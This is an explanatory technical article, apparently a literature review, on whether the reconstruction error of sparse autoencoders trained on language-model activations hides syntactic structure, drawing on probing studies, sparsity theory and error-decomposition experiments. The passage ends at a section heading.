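# Whether Syntactic Information Hides in Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction Error

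## Sparse autoencoders, their error, and the geometry of syntax

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic, which has made SAEs a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The difference between an activation and its approximation is called the reconstruction error. It is an open question whether this error contains the grammatical structure of the sentence the model is processing.

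### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A transformer language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and every layer adds its output to that vector. Let x be the vector's value at one token and one layer, with d coordinates; d is 768 in a small model such as BERT-base and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. A single coordinate or neuron seldom has only one meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and each feature is a direction that runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

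Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The code z has n entries, where n is the width of the SAE and is normally much larger than d. Each entry is a latent, each latent has its own direction (a column of W_dec), and the set of directions is the dictionary. If only three latents are active on a token, with values 2.0, 0.7 and 0.4, then the reconstruction x̂ is the constant vector b_pre plus the three latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The error is the remainder, e = x − x̂, so x = x̂ + e exactly on every token.

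Training has to push in two directions, toward a small error and toward few active latents. The older loss does this with a penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets the weight of this penalty in the loss. A higher λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Because the penalty grows with the size of each active latent, it also shrinks all the values toward zero. Some of the error of an L1-trained SAE therefore comes from using the right directions with values that are too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule: the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the squared error alone. In their comparisons on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

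Two numbers, L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and for a TopK SAE it equals k. Dividing L0 by the width gives the fraction of tokens on which the average latent is active, which is about 0.4% for an L0 of 128 and a width of 32,768 latents. FVU is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, which is the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variance is in the error e.

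### Why the contents of the error matter

If we explain a model's behaviour by listing its active latents, we are describing x̂, but the model computes with x. The difference can be large. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the true activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more lenient measure of recovered loss, which uses the loss after setting the residual stream to zero as its baseline. These 2024 figures are for one SAE, and we can't tell from them what information the reconstructions lost.

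Making the SAE wider may not eliminate the error. Gao and colleagues fitted the error as a function of width and k, and the fit improved substantially when it included a term that does not shrink as the SAE gets wider. Their formula implies that about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained at k = 32, and about 18% at k = 128, however wide the SAE, but this extrapolation to infinite width should not carry much weight. They suggest that the floor may exist because activations contain structure other than sparse features, with pure noise as the extreme case. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained part "dark matter" and split it into a part that is linearly predictable from x and a part that is not.

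The error also matters when researchers change a code from z to z′ to see what one latent does. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that feeding the model W_dec z′ + b_pre also removes e, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from reconstruction. Adding e back gives x + W_dec(z′ − z), which isolates the edit but does not explain what e contributes. If a model uses information in e to choose "is" over "are", even latent edits isolated this way would miss the cause.

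FVU averages over all directions, so it cannot show whether the reconstruction error contains syntactic information. An SAE with an FVU of 0.1 could in principle fail to reproduce any of a subspace that carries less than a tenth of the variance. Answering the question requires knowing where grammatical structure lies in activation space, which the probing literature describes fairly specifically.

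### Sentence structure as distance

A dependency tree connects each word of a sentence to its head, the word on which it grammatically depends. One word, the root, has no head, and every other word has exactly one. Zhou (2026), in *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, a university lecture, works through "The cat chases the mouse". The verb "chases" is the root. "Cat" depends on it as subject and "mouse" as object, and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them:

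| | The | cat | chases | the | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chases** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **mouse** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These distances are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of its edges, because the pairs of words at distance 1 are the edges. When the distances are only approximate, we can rebuild the tree by finding a minimum spanning tree. We start from any word and repeatedly attach the remaining word that is nearest to any word already in the tree, until every word is included.

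Distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the text. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are adjacent in the text but four edges apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one edge apart. Hewitt uses this sentence in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied his paper with Manning, to show why a language model would benefit from tracking the tree. The chef is out of food, not the store, and a plausible next sentence depends on that.

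Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether such distances are present in the word vectors of two language models, the recurrent network ELMo and the transformer BERT. Write h_i for the model's vector at word i (the x of the previous pages, averaged over tokens where a word has several). The structural probe is a single matrix B, and its predicted distance between words i and j is

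‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The language model stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts B to minimise the absolute difference between this quantity and the true tree distance over all word pairs in each sentence of the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked parses. Each sentence's total is divided by the square of its length. Because the same B must work for every sentence, this tests the strict claim that a single linear transformation of activation space makes distances between words match their distances in the tree.

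In the ideal case, squared distances between word vectors can exactly match distances in the tree. Suppose each edge of the tree has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and each word sits at the sum of the edge vectors between it and the root. In the example, with edge vectors a, b, c and d′, "chases" sits at the origin, "cat" at a, "mouse" at b, the first "the" at a + c and the second at b + d′. The difference between the two articles is a + c − b − d′, whose squared length is 4, as in the table. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of edges between them. Hewitt and Manning report only that squared distances worked better in practice, and leave open why. This construction shows that the target is attainable, but not how a trained model attains it.

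Their main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of true tree edges that appear in the spanning tree built from predicted distances. BERT-large reached 82.5% at layer 15, BERT-base 79.8% at layer 7, and ELMo 77.0% at its first layer. Joining each word to the next scores 48.9%, because English has many short dependencies. A stronger baseline, which passes ELMo's word embeddings through a recurrent layer with random weights, scores 59.8%. The architecture and the probe alone therefore don't account for roughly 17 points of ELMo's score. A separate probe fits squared vector length to depth in the tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the word it predicted to be shallowest was the true root in 90.1% of sentences.

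Hewitt and Manning's most relevant finding for SAEs is that increasing the rank of B, the number of dimensions it maps into, beyond 64 or 128 did not further improve parsing accuracy. The vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning note, but do not explain, that all three models needed about the same rank. The probe's known limits, including its sensitivity to word meaning as well as structure, affect how its scores should be interpreted in later tests.

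### Relation types and agreement

A set of distances cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". The depth probe would give the direction of an edge, but not the type of relation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, add the type with a "polar probe". This probe is also a single matrix whose distances indicate which words are linked, but its training loss has a second term for angles. The term encourages the difference vectors h_i − h_j of linked pairs, after the mapping, to point the same way if the pairs have the same relation, such as verb to subject, and at right angles if their relations differ. To classify a new pair, the method computes the average vector for each relation type and picks the one most nearly parallel to the pair's vector. The sign of the match indicates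 which word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on the English Web Treebank and tested BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The last two matter here because they predict text from left to right, like the models researchers usually train SAEs on. Relation types were scored by AUC, the probability that two relations of the same type look more alike than two of different types. Guessing would score 50%. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw activations without a probe 80%, so the structural probe discards some information about relation types that the activations contain. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the raw activations score well because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters. If so, an SAE could preserve word classes, and therefore enough information to guess relation types fairly well, while losing the distances that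 define the syntax tree.

The stricter score, the share of edges with the link, direction and label all correct, was 70.2% for BERT-large, 60.6% for Mistral-7B and 62.9% for Llama-2-7B, all at layer 16. The richer code is still compact, as performance on Llama-2-7B peaked at about 128 of 4,096 dimensions.

A successful probe shows that a linear map can extract the information, and Zhou's lecture distinguishes this from the claim that the model uses it. Some evidence of use comes from Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. They projected ELMo and BERT vectors into fewer and fewer dimensions and trained a small nonlinear classifier on the result, to find the fewest dimensions that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. Part of speech and relation labels needed ten dimensions or fewer, and finding a word's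 head needed up to about twenty. Arbitrary labels mostly needed far more. At BERT's layer 4, for instance, part of speech needed 6 dimensions and a made-up labelling of the same words needed 128. These subspaces don't correspond to a few neurons, since Hernandez and Andreas had to keep more than half of the coordinates when they could only keep or delete whole ones.

They then removed the subspaces from BERT's final layer. A 3-dimensional subspace separates verb forms from each other, and a 4-dimensional one separates noun forms. The test sentences required subject and verb to agree in number across a distracting noun, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Removing the verb subspace weakened BERT's preference for the correct verb form but hardly affected its choice of subject noun. Removing the noun subspace did the reverse. BERT still assigned verbs a total probability of 0.50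 in the verb position, against 0.54 before. The test suites are small, at 13 sentences with four variants each, and the intervention touches only the last layer of one model. Even so, the result shows that deleting under 1% of the dimensions can damage grammar selectively. An error vector that is small overall could do the same if it fell in those directions.

### A dense signal in a small space

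SAEs suit features that are usually absent. Shu and colleagues describe one that OpenAI found in GPT-4, which responds to remarks about human flaws. Its value is zero on most tokens, so a sparse code has to represent it only on the few tokens where it occurs. By contrast, every word has a position in a dependency tree. In the idealised construction above, only the root of each sentence sits at the origin, and all the other words have non-zero coordinates. Information like this, which takes a non-negligible value on most tokens, is a dense signal.

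It is also low-rank, meaning it fits in a small share of the available dimensions, about 6% for a 64-dimensional probe on BERT-large and 3% for the polar probe on Llama-2-7B. Low rank and rarity are separate properties. The remark about human flaws corresponds to a single direction that is nearly always off, while the tree uses dozens of directions together, with graded values, at nearly every word. Number agreement falls in between because it needs only a few dimensions but involves nouns and verbs, which appear in almost every sentence.

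The subspace is dense as a whole, but each direction inside it need not be in use all the time. A 64-dimensional space has room for many more than 64 sparse features in superposition, such as one for the subject of a relative clause and another for the object of a preposition. At every word, some of them would be active, so a linear probe would detect a dense signal, yet an SAE could represent it sparsely. The probing results are compatible both with this account and with one in which every direction is constantly in use.

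### Three hypotheses

Because the structural probe is linear before it squares, the split of an activation into reconstruction and error carries straight over to it. With Δ for the difference between two words,

BΔx = BΔx̂ + BΔe

and the predicted tree distance is therefore

‖BΔx‖² = ‖BΔx̂‖² + ‖BΔe‖² + 2(BΔx̂)·(BΔe)

Tree distance can thus come from the reconstruction, the error, or a combination of the two through the last term. Three hypotheses about real SAEs follow. They are not strictly exclusive, since an SAE may treat relation types one way and distances another.

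**Syntax is lost to the error.** On this view, syntax is present at every word, so encoding it would take too many active latents under the sparsity constraint. The SAE instead encodes rarer features that reduce the loss with fewer activations. A probe trained on e should then recover trees well, and better than one trained on x̂, which should do badly. Putting e back into the model should restore grammatical behaviour that the reconstruction had impaired. This is the worst case for anyone who interprets a model through its latents, because searching the dictionary would not reveal the structure.

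**Syntax is in the reconstruction but scattered over many latents.** In this case, trees would be recoverable from the full reconstruction vector x̂, but no small set of latents would represent subjecthood or depth. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A concept may split across several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb a broader property, so that the general latent stays inactive where it would be expected to fire. Either way, an inactive latent does not mean that the information is absent, so failing to find a "subject" latent is weak evidence that syntax is in the reconstruction error.

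**Syntax is largely kept, and the error is mostly something else.** The error might consist of rare features that a wider SAE would learn, noise, or faults in the encoder. A probe on x̂ should then score nearly as well as one on x, and a probe on e should do little better than the simple baselines. A little grammatical information could still end up in e, so the size of the gap matters more than whether a probe on e scores above zero.

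Researchers could choose between them directly by fitting a structural probe separately to activations, reconstructions and errors from the same sentences, but no published study appears to have done so. The available evidence is mostly indirect. The first part concerns the mathematical question of whether we should expect a sparsity penalty to drop a dense signal at all.

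## Mathematical reasons why sparsity could drop a dense signal

The L1 penalty and the TopK rule, the two common ways of making an SAE's code sparse, both discard small contributions. Whether they would discard syntax depends on how large the syntactic part of an activation is along each direction it uses, and on what else the SAE could represent instead.

### Shrinkage along one direction

Take one latent whose direction is at right angles to all the others, and let a be the activation's coordinate along that direction. The best value z for the latent minimises

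(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The slope of this expression is 2(z − a) + λ, which equals zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is above λ/2, this is the best value, so the penalty shrinks the coordinate by a fixed λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the solution is negative and the constraint rules it out. The loss then rises as z increases from zero, so the best value is zero. With λ = 0.4, a coordinate of 1.0 becomes 0.8, a coordinate of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a coordinate of 0.15 becomes 0.

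This rule can remove one signal and preserve most of another, even when both have the same average squared size. Suppose one direction has a coordinate of 1 on every token, and another has a coordinate of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. Both have an average squared value of 1. If λ/2 is 2, the first signal goes entirely to the error, while the second shrinks from 10 to 8, which leaves only 4% of its squared size in the error. The threshold applies to each token separately, so a dense signal with equally large coordinates would also be mostly preserved. Syntactic information could be lost if its signal is present at every word but small at each one.

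Shrinkage also makes probes on the error harder to interpret. When a coordinate is strong enough to survive, its error has size λ/2 and the same sign as the coordinate. A probe trained on e could therefore recover the sign of a coordinate that the reconstruction has mostly kept. Even if a probe scores high on the error of an L1-trained SAE, x̂ may contain nearly all of the same information. TopK doesn't penalize size, so it doesn't cause this shrinkage error.

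### A signal spread over many directions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) extends the one-direction result to a signal with many dimensions. It treats a model's activations on step-by-step reasoning text as the sum of a single "cue" direction, such as the one for the word "wait", and a component that varies with the phrasing and the steps of the argument. This second component has an average squared size of b² and spreads evenly over r directions, with an independent Gaussian coordinate in each. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, all at right angles, so any loss comes from the sparsity rule alone.

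Each of the r coordinates has a typical size of b/√r. Let u be the L1 threshold divided by that size, so u = λ√r/(2b). Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the code for the spread-out component is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

When a signal of fixed size b is spread over more directions, each coordinate gets smaller but the threshold λ/2 doesn't change, and the bound on how much of b² is kept falls exponentially in the number of directions, r. If λ/2 is a fifth of b, an exact expression in the proof shows that 15% of b² is kept for 25 directions and about 1% for 100. A single cue of size b would keep 64% at the same penalty.

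Their second theorem concerns TopK. If K slots are available for the r directions, the code recovers on average at most this fraction of the component:

(K/r) · (2 ln(2r) + 2)

This bound is of order K log r / r, so it goes to zero if r grows while K stays fixed. At the ranks that probes find for syntax, however, it is of little use. For r = 64, it exceeds 1 once K reaches 6, which is no constraint on a fraction. For Gaussian coordinates, we can calculate the actual loss, which is milder. TopK selects the largest coordinates separately for each token, so when r is large, the largest quarter hold about 72% of the squared size and the largest half hold about 93%.

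It is unclear whether a syntactic subspace meets these assumptions. The subspace for tree distances is fairly high-dimensional, with 64 or more dimensions, but the subspaces that Hernandez and Andreas removed to disrupt number agreement had only three or four. It is also doubtful that variance is spread evenly across the subspace, since probes find directions from which a property can be recovered and do not measure how much variance each direction carries. The Gaussian assumption matters more. A Gaussian component has the same distribution however we rotate the axes, so no dictionary makes its code sparse. The theorems therefore assume that the subspace is not made up of sparse features in superposition. That assumption is reasonable for "all the ways of phrasing an argument" but questionable for grammar, where relations such as subject and object may be discrete types.

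Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified and intended as motivation, and they say that their results don't exclude information spread over many latents. The advantage of the cue is the part that applies most easily to syntax. An SAE could have a clean latent for the word "who" and still lose the position of the relative clause that "who" introduces. In their experiments across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of candidate "reasoning" latents. A latent that looks syntactic needs the same check before anyone cites it as evidence that the SAE has preserved the syntax tree.

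### What a dense direction costs

There is also a good argument that sparsity might not drop a dense signal. An SAE latent can't be negative, so it covers only half of a line through the origin, and a coordinate that takes both signs needs two latents with opposite directions. Only one of them is active on any token, so the pair uses a single active slot. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it doubles the number of latents for each axis, and *AbsTopK* (2025) avoids it by letting latents take negative values.

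*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such opposed pairs from a fully solvable model of data that vary along one line. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found them among the most frequently active latents of trained SAEs.

A dense subspace of rank r therefore needs about 2r latents, up to r of which are active on each token. A 64-dimensional subspace would need 128 latents, only 0.4% of a dictionary of 32,768. But up to 64 of them would be active on each token, which is half of the active latents allowed at an L0 of 128 and more than the total allowed at an L0 of 60.

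If training reduces squared error as far as the slots allow, a dense direction should enter the code when it explains more variance than the least useful slot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the syntactic subspace has rank 32 and holds 4% of the variance, divided equally, so that each direction holds 0.125%. Suppose also that at L0 = 60 the last slot explains 0.3% of the variance. Replacing the 32 least useful slots with syntactic directions would then gain 4 percentage points of explained variance and lose at least 9.6, so the SAE has lower error without syntax. Now suppose that at L0 = 200 the last slot explains only 0.05%. Syntactic directions should replace the least useful slots as long as those slots each explain less than 0.125%. If usefulness declines gradually from slot to slot, all 32 directions enter the code.

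The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs allows a rough comparison with real slots. With its constants filled in, the normalised error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Differentiating with respect to k gives the value of one more slot. With about 131,000 latents, that value is 0.10 percentage points at k = 60 and 0.024 at k = 200, both lower than in the example. By this formula, a direction with 0.125% of the variance would become worth a slot at a k of about 50. Widening the SAE to 16 million latents lowers the value at k = 60 only from 0.10 to 0.08. If the slot argument is right, extra width should therefore help a dense signal much less than extra active latents would.

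A dense signal without slots should appear in the formula's second term, the floor that remains at any width. This floor falls by less than two percentage points between k = 60 and k = 200, leaving little room for a large dense component to enter the code over that range. But Gao and colleagues fitted the law at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model, whereas BERT-base's structural probe did best near the middle. The comparison shows that the variance a slot explains is roughly the right size for the argument to matter. It can't show whether syntactic directions have enough variance to get slots, because that requires measuring their variance in the same model.

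### What a sparsity sweep should show

Researchers can test this argument by training several SAEs on the same layer, with the same width and increasing L0. Probes should find the trees mainly in the error at low L0 and mainly in the reconstruction x̂ at high L0. The probe's score on x̂ would probably climb gradually, because the syntactic directions with the most variance would enter first. A property that needs only a few of these directions could then be recoverable from x̂ at an L0 where the full tree is not. The shift would be abrupt if every syntactic direction had the same variance.

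A rising score alone would not confirm the argument, because a larger L0 improves the reconstruction of nearly everything. Syntax would have to improve faster than the overall FVU, or faster than a comparison signal of similar variance that occurs on few tokens. Increasing the width at a fixed L0 gives a second test. A wider SAE should recover much of the missing syntax if it consists of rare constructions, but should help little if it is a dense signal dropped for lack of slots. A score on x̂ that is already high at low L0 and stays flat as L0 increases would count against the slot argument, unless the syntactic directions hold a lot of variance.

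### Syntax in fragments

Between keeping a full set of axes and dropping the subspace, an SAE can also cover it piece by piece, with different latents for different regions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many latents this takes. Consider a feature that fills part of an r-dimensional space, with vectors of length t, and require every one of them to be within a distance ε of its approximation. If at most s latents may be active for the feature at once, and s is smaller than r, then the number N of latents must satisfy

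N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((r − s)/s)

where C depends on r, s and the size of the region the feature fills. If s is at least r, then r directions are enough and the error is zero (this counts directions that can take both signs, so a standard SAE would need the opposed pairs described above).

For a fixed s, the number of latents required grows exponentially with the dimension r. If r = 64 and the allowed error is a tenth of the length, the dictionary would need 10⁶³ times C latents with one active, about ten million times C with eight active, and about ten times C with 32 active. By the theorem, a dictionary with too few active latents must either fragment the feature across many latents or accept a larger error. Like the results of Ma and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the feature takes every value in some region of the space. A feature that takes a few dozen discrete values, one for each grammatical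 relation, would need only a few dozen latents.

Even with enough slots, the L1 penalty encourages fragmentation. To reach the point (1, 1) in a plane, two latents along the axes need values that add up to 2, while a single latent along the diagonal needs a value of 1.41. The diagonal latent incurs a smaller penalty, although it adds nothing to what the dictionary can represent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such in-between direction lowers the average loss when the data is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

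They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations. Each activation was the sum of four features drawn from 256, and each feature had a known subspace of up to 16 dimensions. The table shows how many latents accounted for 90% of the SAE's contribution within a feature's subspace, and how much of the variance in that subspace the SAE explained.

| Dimension of the feature | Latents at L0 = 64 | Latents at L0 = 32 | Variance explained at L0 = 64 | Variance explained at L0 = 32 |
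|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

At the larger budget, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as the opposed-pair argument predicts. When L0 fell to 32, features of up to 12 dimensions were hardly affected, but 16-dimensional ones broke into hundreds of pieces and lost more than half of their variance. Each feature was present in only about one activation in 64, so the experiment doesn't model a syntactic subspace, which would need active latents at every word.

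Language models show fragmentation too, at least for concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week, whose values lie along curved shapes (manifolds) in activation space. They distinguish three outcomes:

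- Compact capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape.
- Shattering, in which separate latents cover separate regions of the shape.
- Dilution, in which many latents with overlapping regions share it.

In synthetic data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found shattering at low L0, compact capture near L0 = 4, and dilution above that. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. These SAEs showed dilution, needing many more latents to rebuild a shape than the space containing it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the work, gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

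Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE that reconstructs well must have preserved the geometry, so only the geometry's organisation is in doubt. This is convincing for shapes that account for much of the variance. The SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, but the unexplained part could still contain a subspace as small as the one in the illustrative example. They cite the polar probe's account of syntax as an example of such geometry but did not test it.

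The same paper also proves a guarantee of compact capture, but it is of little use at syntactic ranks. For an r-dimensional shape, the guarantee requires the cosine between any two dictionary directions to be below 1/(2r − 1), which is 0.2 when r = 3 and less than 0.008 when r = 64. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions already have a typical cosine of about 0.016.

Grammatical categories are also likely to fragment because they are nested. For example, the subject of a relative clause is also a subject. One of Dorrell's conditions for an optimal L1 dictionary is that no latent is active only when another is active, so the dictionary can't have both a general "subject" latent and a "subject of a relative clause" latent. It has to split subjects into separate kinds. Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary continues this splitting until every distinct direction in the data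 has its own latent.

If syntax is fragmented across many latents, raising L0 could bring it into x̂ without gathering it into a few of them. A probe on the whole reconstruction might then improve while a probe on the ten best latents stayed poor. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping related latents for colours, days and temperature. Similarity between the latents' directions failed to recover the groups, because latents that cover neighbouring parts of a shape need not point the same way. Grouping latents that were active together worked much better.

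As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE, which selects whole groups of latents for each token and lets every latent in a selected group take any value. On GPT-2 small they used 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. A linear classifier given a single group identified which member of a category was present, such as which weekday or colour, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% when given six latents from the best ordinary SAE. Reconstruction was slightly worse, recovering 98.7% of the language-modelling loss compared with 99.6% for TopK. None of their ten categories is grammatical, and a subspace with 64 dimensions would be far larger than the groups of six or eight latents that they trained on language models.

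## Direct measurements of the error vector

If an SAE drops a signal that the model relies on, replacing activations with their reconstructions should disturb the model more than random errors of the same size would. A March 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small seemed to show this. It measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which grows as two probability distributions differ more. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random vectors at the same distance from the true activation.

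Much of this gap came from the choice of baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the model reacts more strongly to changes along those directions. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test, replacing the random vector with the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences, though the match varied considerably between layers.

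This result removes a reason to think that the error contains something unusually important. It doesn't show that the error is free of syntax, because two real activations differ in syntax as well as in everything else. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) later found a ratio of about 3 in a larger model, OpenLLaMA-3B, but used the older random baseline.

### Predicting the error from the activation

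Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

One regression predicts the squared length of the error from a single direction a, and the other predicts the whole error vector from a d × d matrix b:

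‖e‖² ≈ a·x

e ≈ bx

Linear predictions of the error vector's squared length explained between 70% and 95% of its variance, depending on the model, layer and SAE. Linear predictions of the error vector itself explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, with lower values for wider SAEs and for higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise these results by saying that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length are linearly predictable.

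They explain the predictable length by treating the error as a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are usually off. A feature whose value is either 0 or 3 adds 0 or 9 to the squared length, and a·x can match this exactly by giving the feature's direction a weight of 3. But a coordinate that alternates between +1 and −1 always adds 1, so the error could contain a dense signal of this kind without affecting the regression.

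Wider SAEs also mostly have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a single constant. This pattern would appear if SAEs dropped a dense signal because they had too few active latents, but tokens can also be hard to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to grammar.

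### What the two parts may contain

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a component that doesn't fit in any low-dimensional subspace. In their model, an SAE learns only the most common features, so its error has three sources: the features it hasn't learned, the additional component, and its mistakes in representing the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear part of the error, bx, comes mostly from the first two sources, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear part, e − bx.

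To check this interpretation, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, hid some of its latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the second and third sources had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations being structured like an SAE's reconstructions.

Results from trained SAEs fit the same account but don't prove it. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank as width increased while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues also took one SAE whose error was split about equally between the two parts and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part reached an FVU of about 0.54, against 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an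 automated test of interpretability. These differences are small. The SAE trained on the linear part also left more than half of the variance in that part unexplained, so the linear part may contain more than sparse features that the original SAE missed.

Lost syntax would probably be in the linear part of the error. If an SAE dropped a syntactic subspace completely, its error would contain Px, an exact linear function of x, where P is the projection onto that subspace. By the slot argument, this component should remain as the SAE gets wider. Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and predicted that some linear error would remain even in very wide SAEs. A dropped dense signal could explain this remaining error, but its content is unknown.

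The nonlinear part of the error is less likely to contain a whole missing subspace. Since e = x − x̂, and x predicts itself perfectly, the part of e that x can't linearly predict is the same as the part of x̂ that it can't linearly predict, with the sign reversed. The nonlinear part therefore comes from how the SAE selects and scales its latents. On the data used for the fit, it is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, including any syntactic ones. It could still contain some of the content of a sparse grammatical feature in superposition, because such a feature isn't exactly a linear function of x.

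Both parts affect the model's predictions. Adding either one back to x̂ reduced the language-modelling loss roughly in proportion to its size.

### Why predictable error need not be missing information

A high score for e ≈ bx doesn't show whether the reconstruction has lost syntactic information. Suppose one SAE shrinks every activation by a tenth, so x̂ = 0.9x and e = 0.1x. Suppose another removes Px, the activation's projection onto a syntactic subspace, so x̂ = x − Px and e = Px. In both cases x predicts e perfectly. But a structural probe refitted to the first SAE's reconstructions would recover trees as well as it does from x, while the second SAE's reconstructions would have nothing left in that subspace.

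Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predicted error bx has a cosine of only about 0.5 with x, whereas uniform shrinkage would give a cosine of 1. Uneven shrinkage could still produce a cosine below 1. For example, if an activation has coordinates 10 and 1 and the SAE subtracts 0.5 from each, the error has a cosine of 0.77 with the activation, although both coordinates are still present in the reconstruction. More small coordinates would lower the cosine further.

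Some of the error also seems to come from the encoder's poor use of the dictionary. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed but replaced the encoder with a slower search for better values. This reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Claflin trained a second network to predict the error of an OpenLLaMA-3B SAE from that SAE's own latents, and adding its predictions to the reconstruction reduced the error by 23%. Nearly all of the correction was linear in the latents. Because this part of the error can be computed from the latents, any syntactic information a probe found in it would still be present in them.

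### Curvature as another source of lasting error

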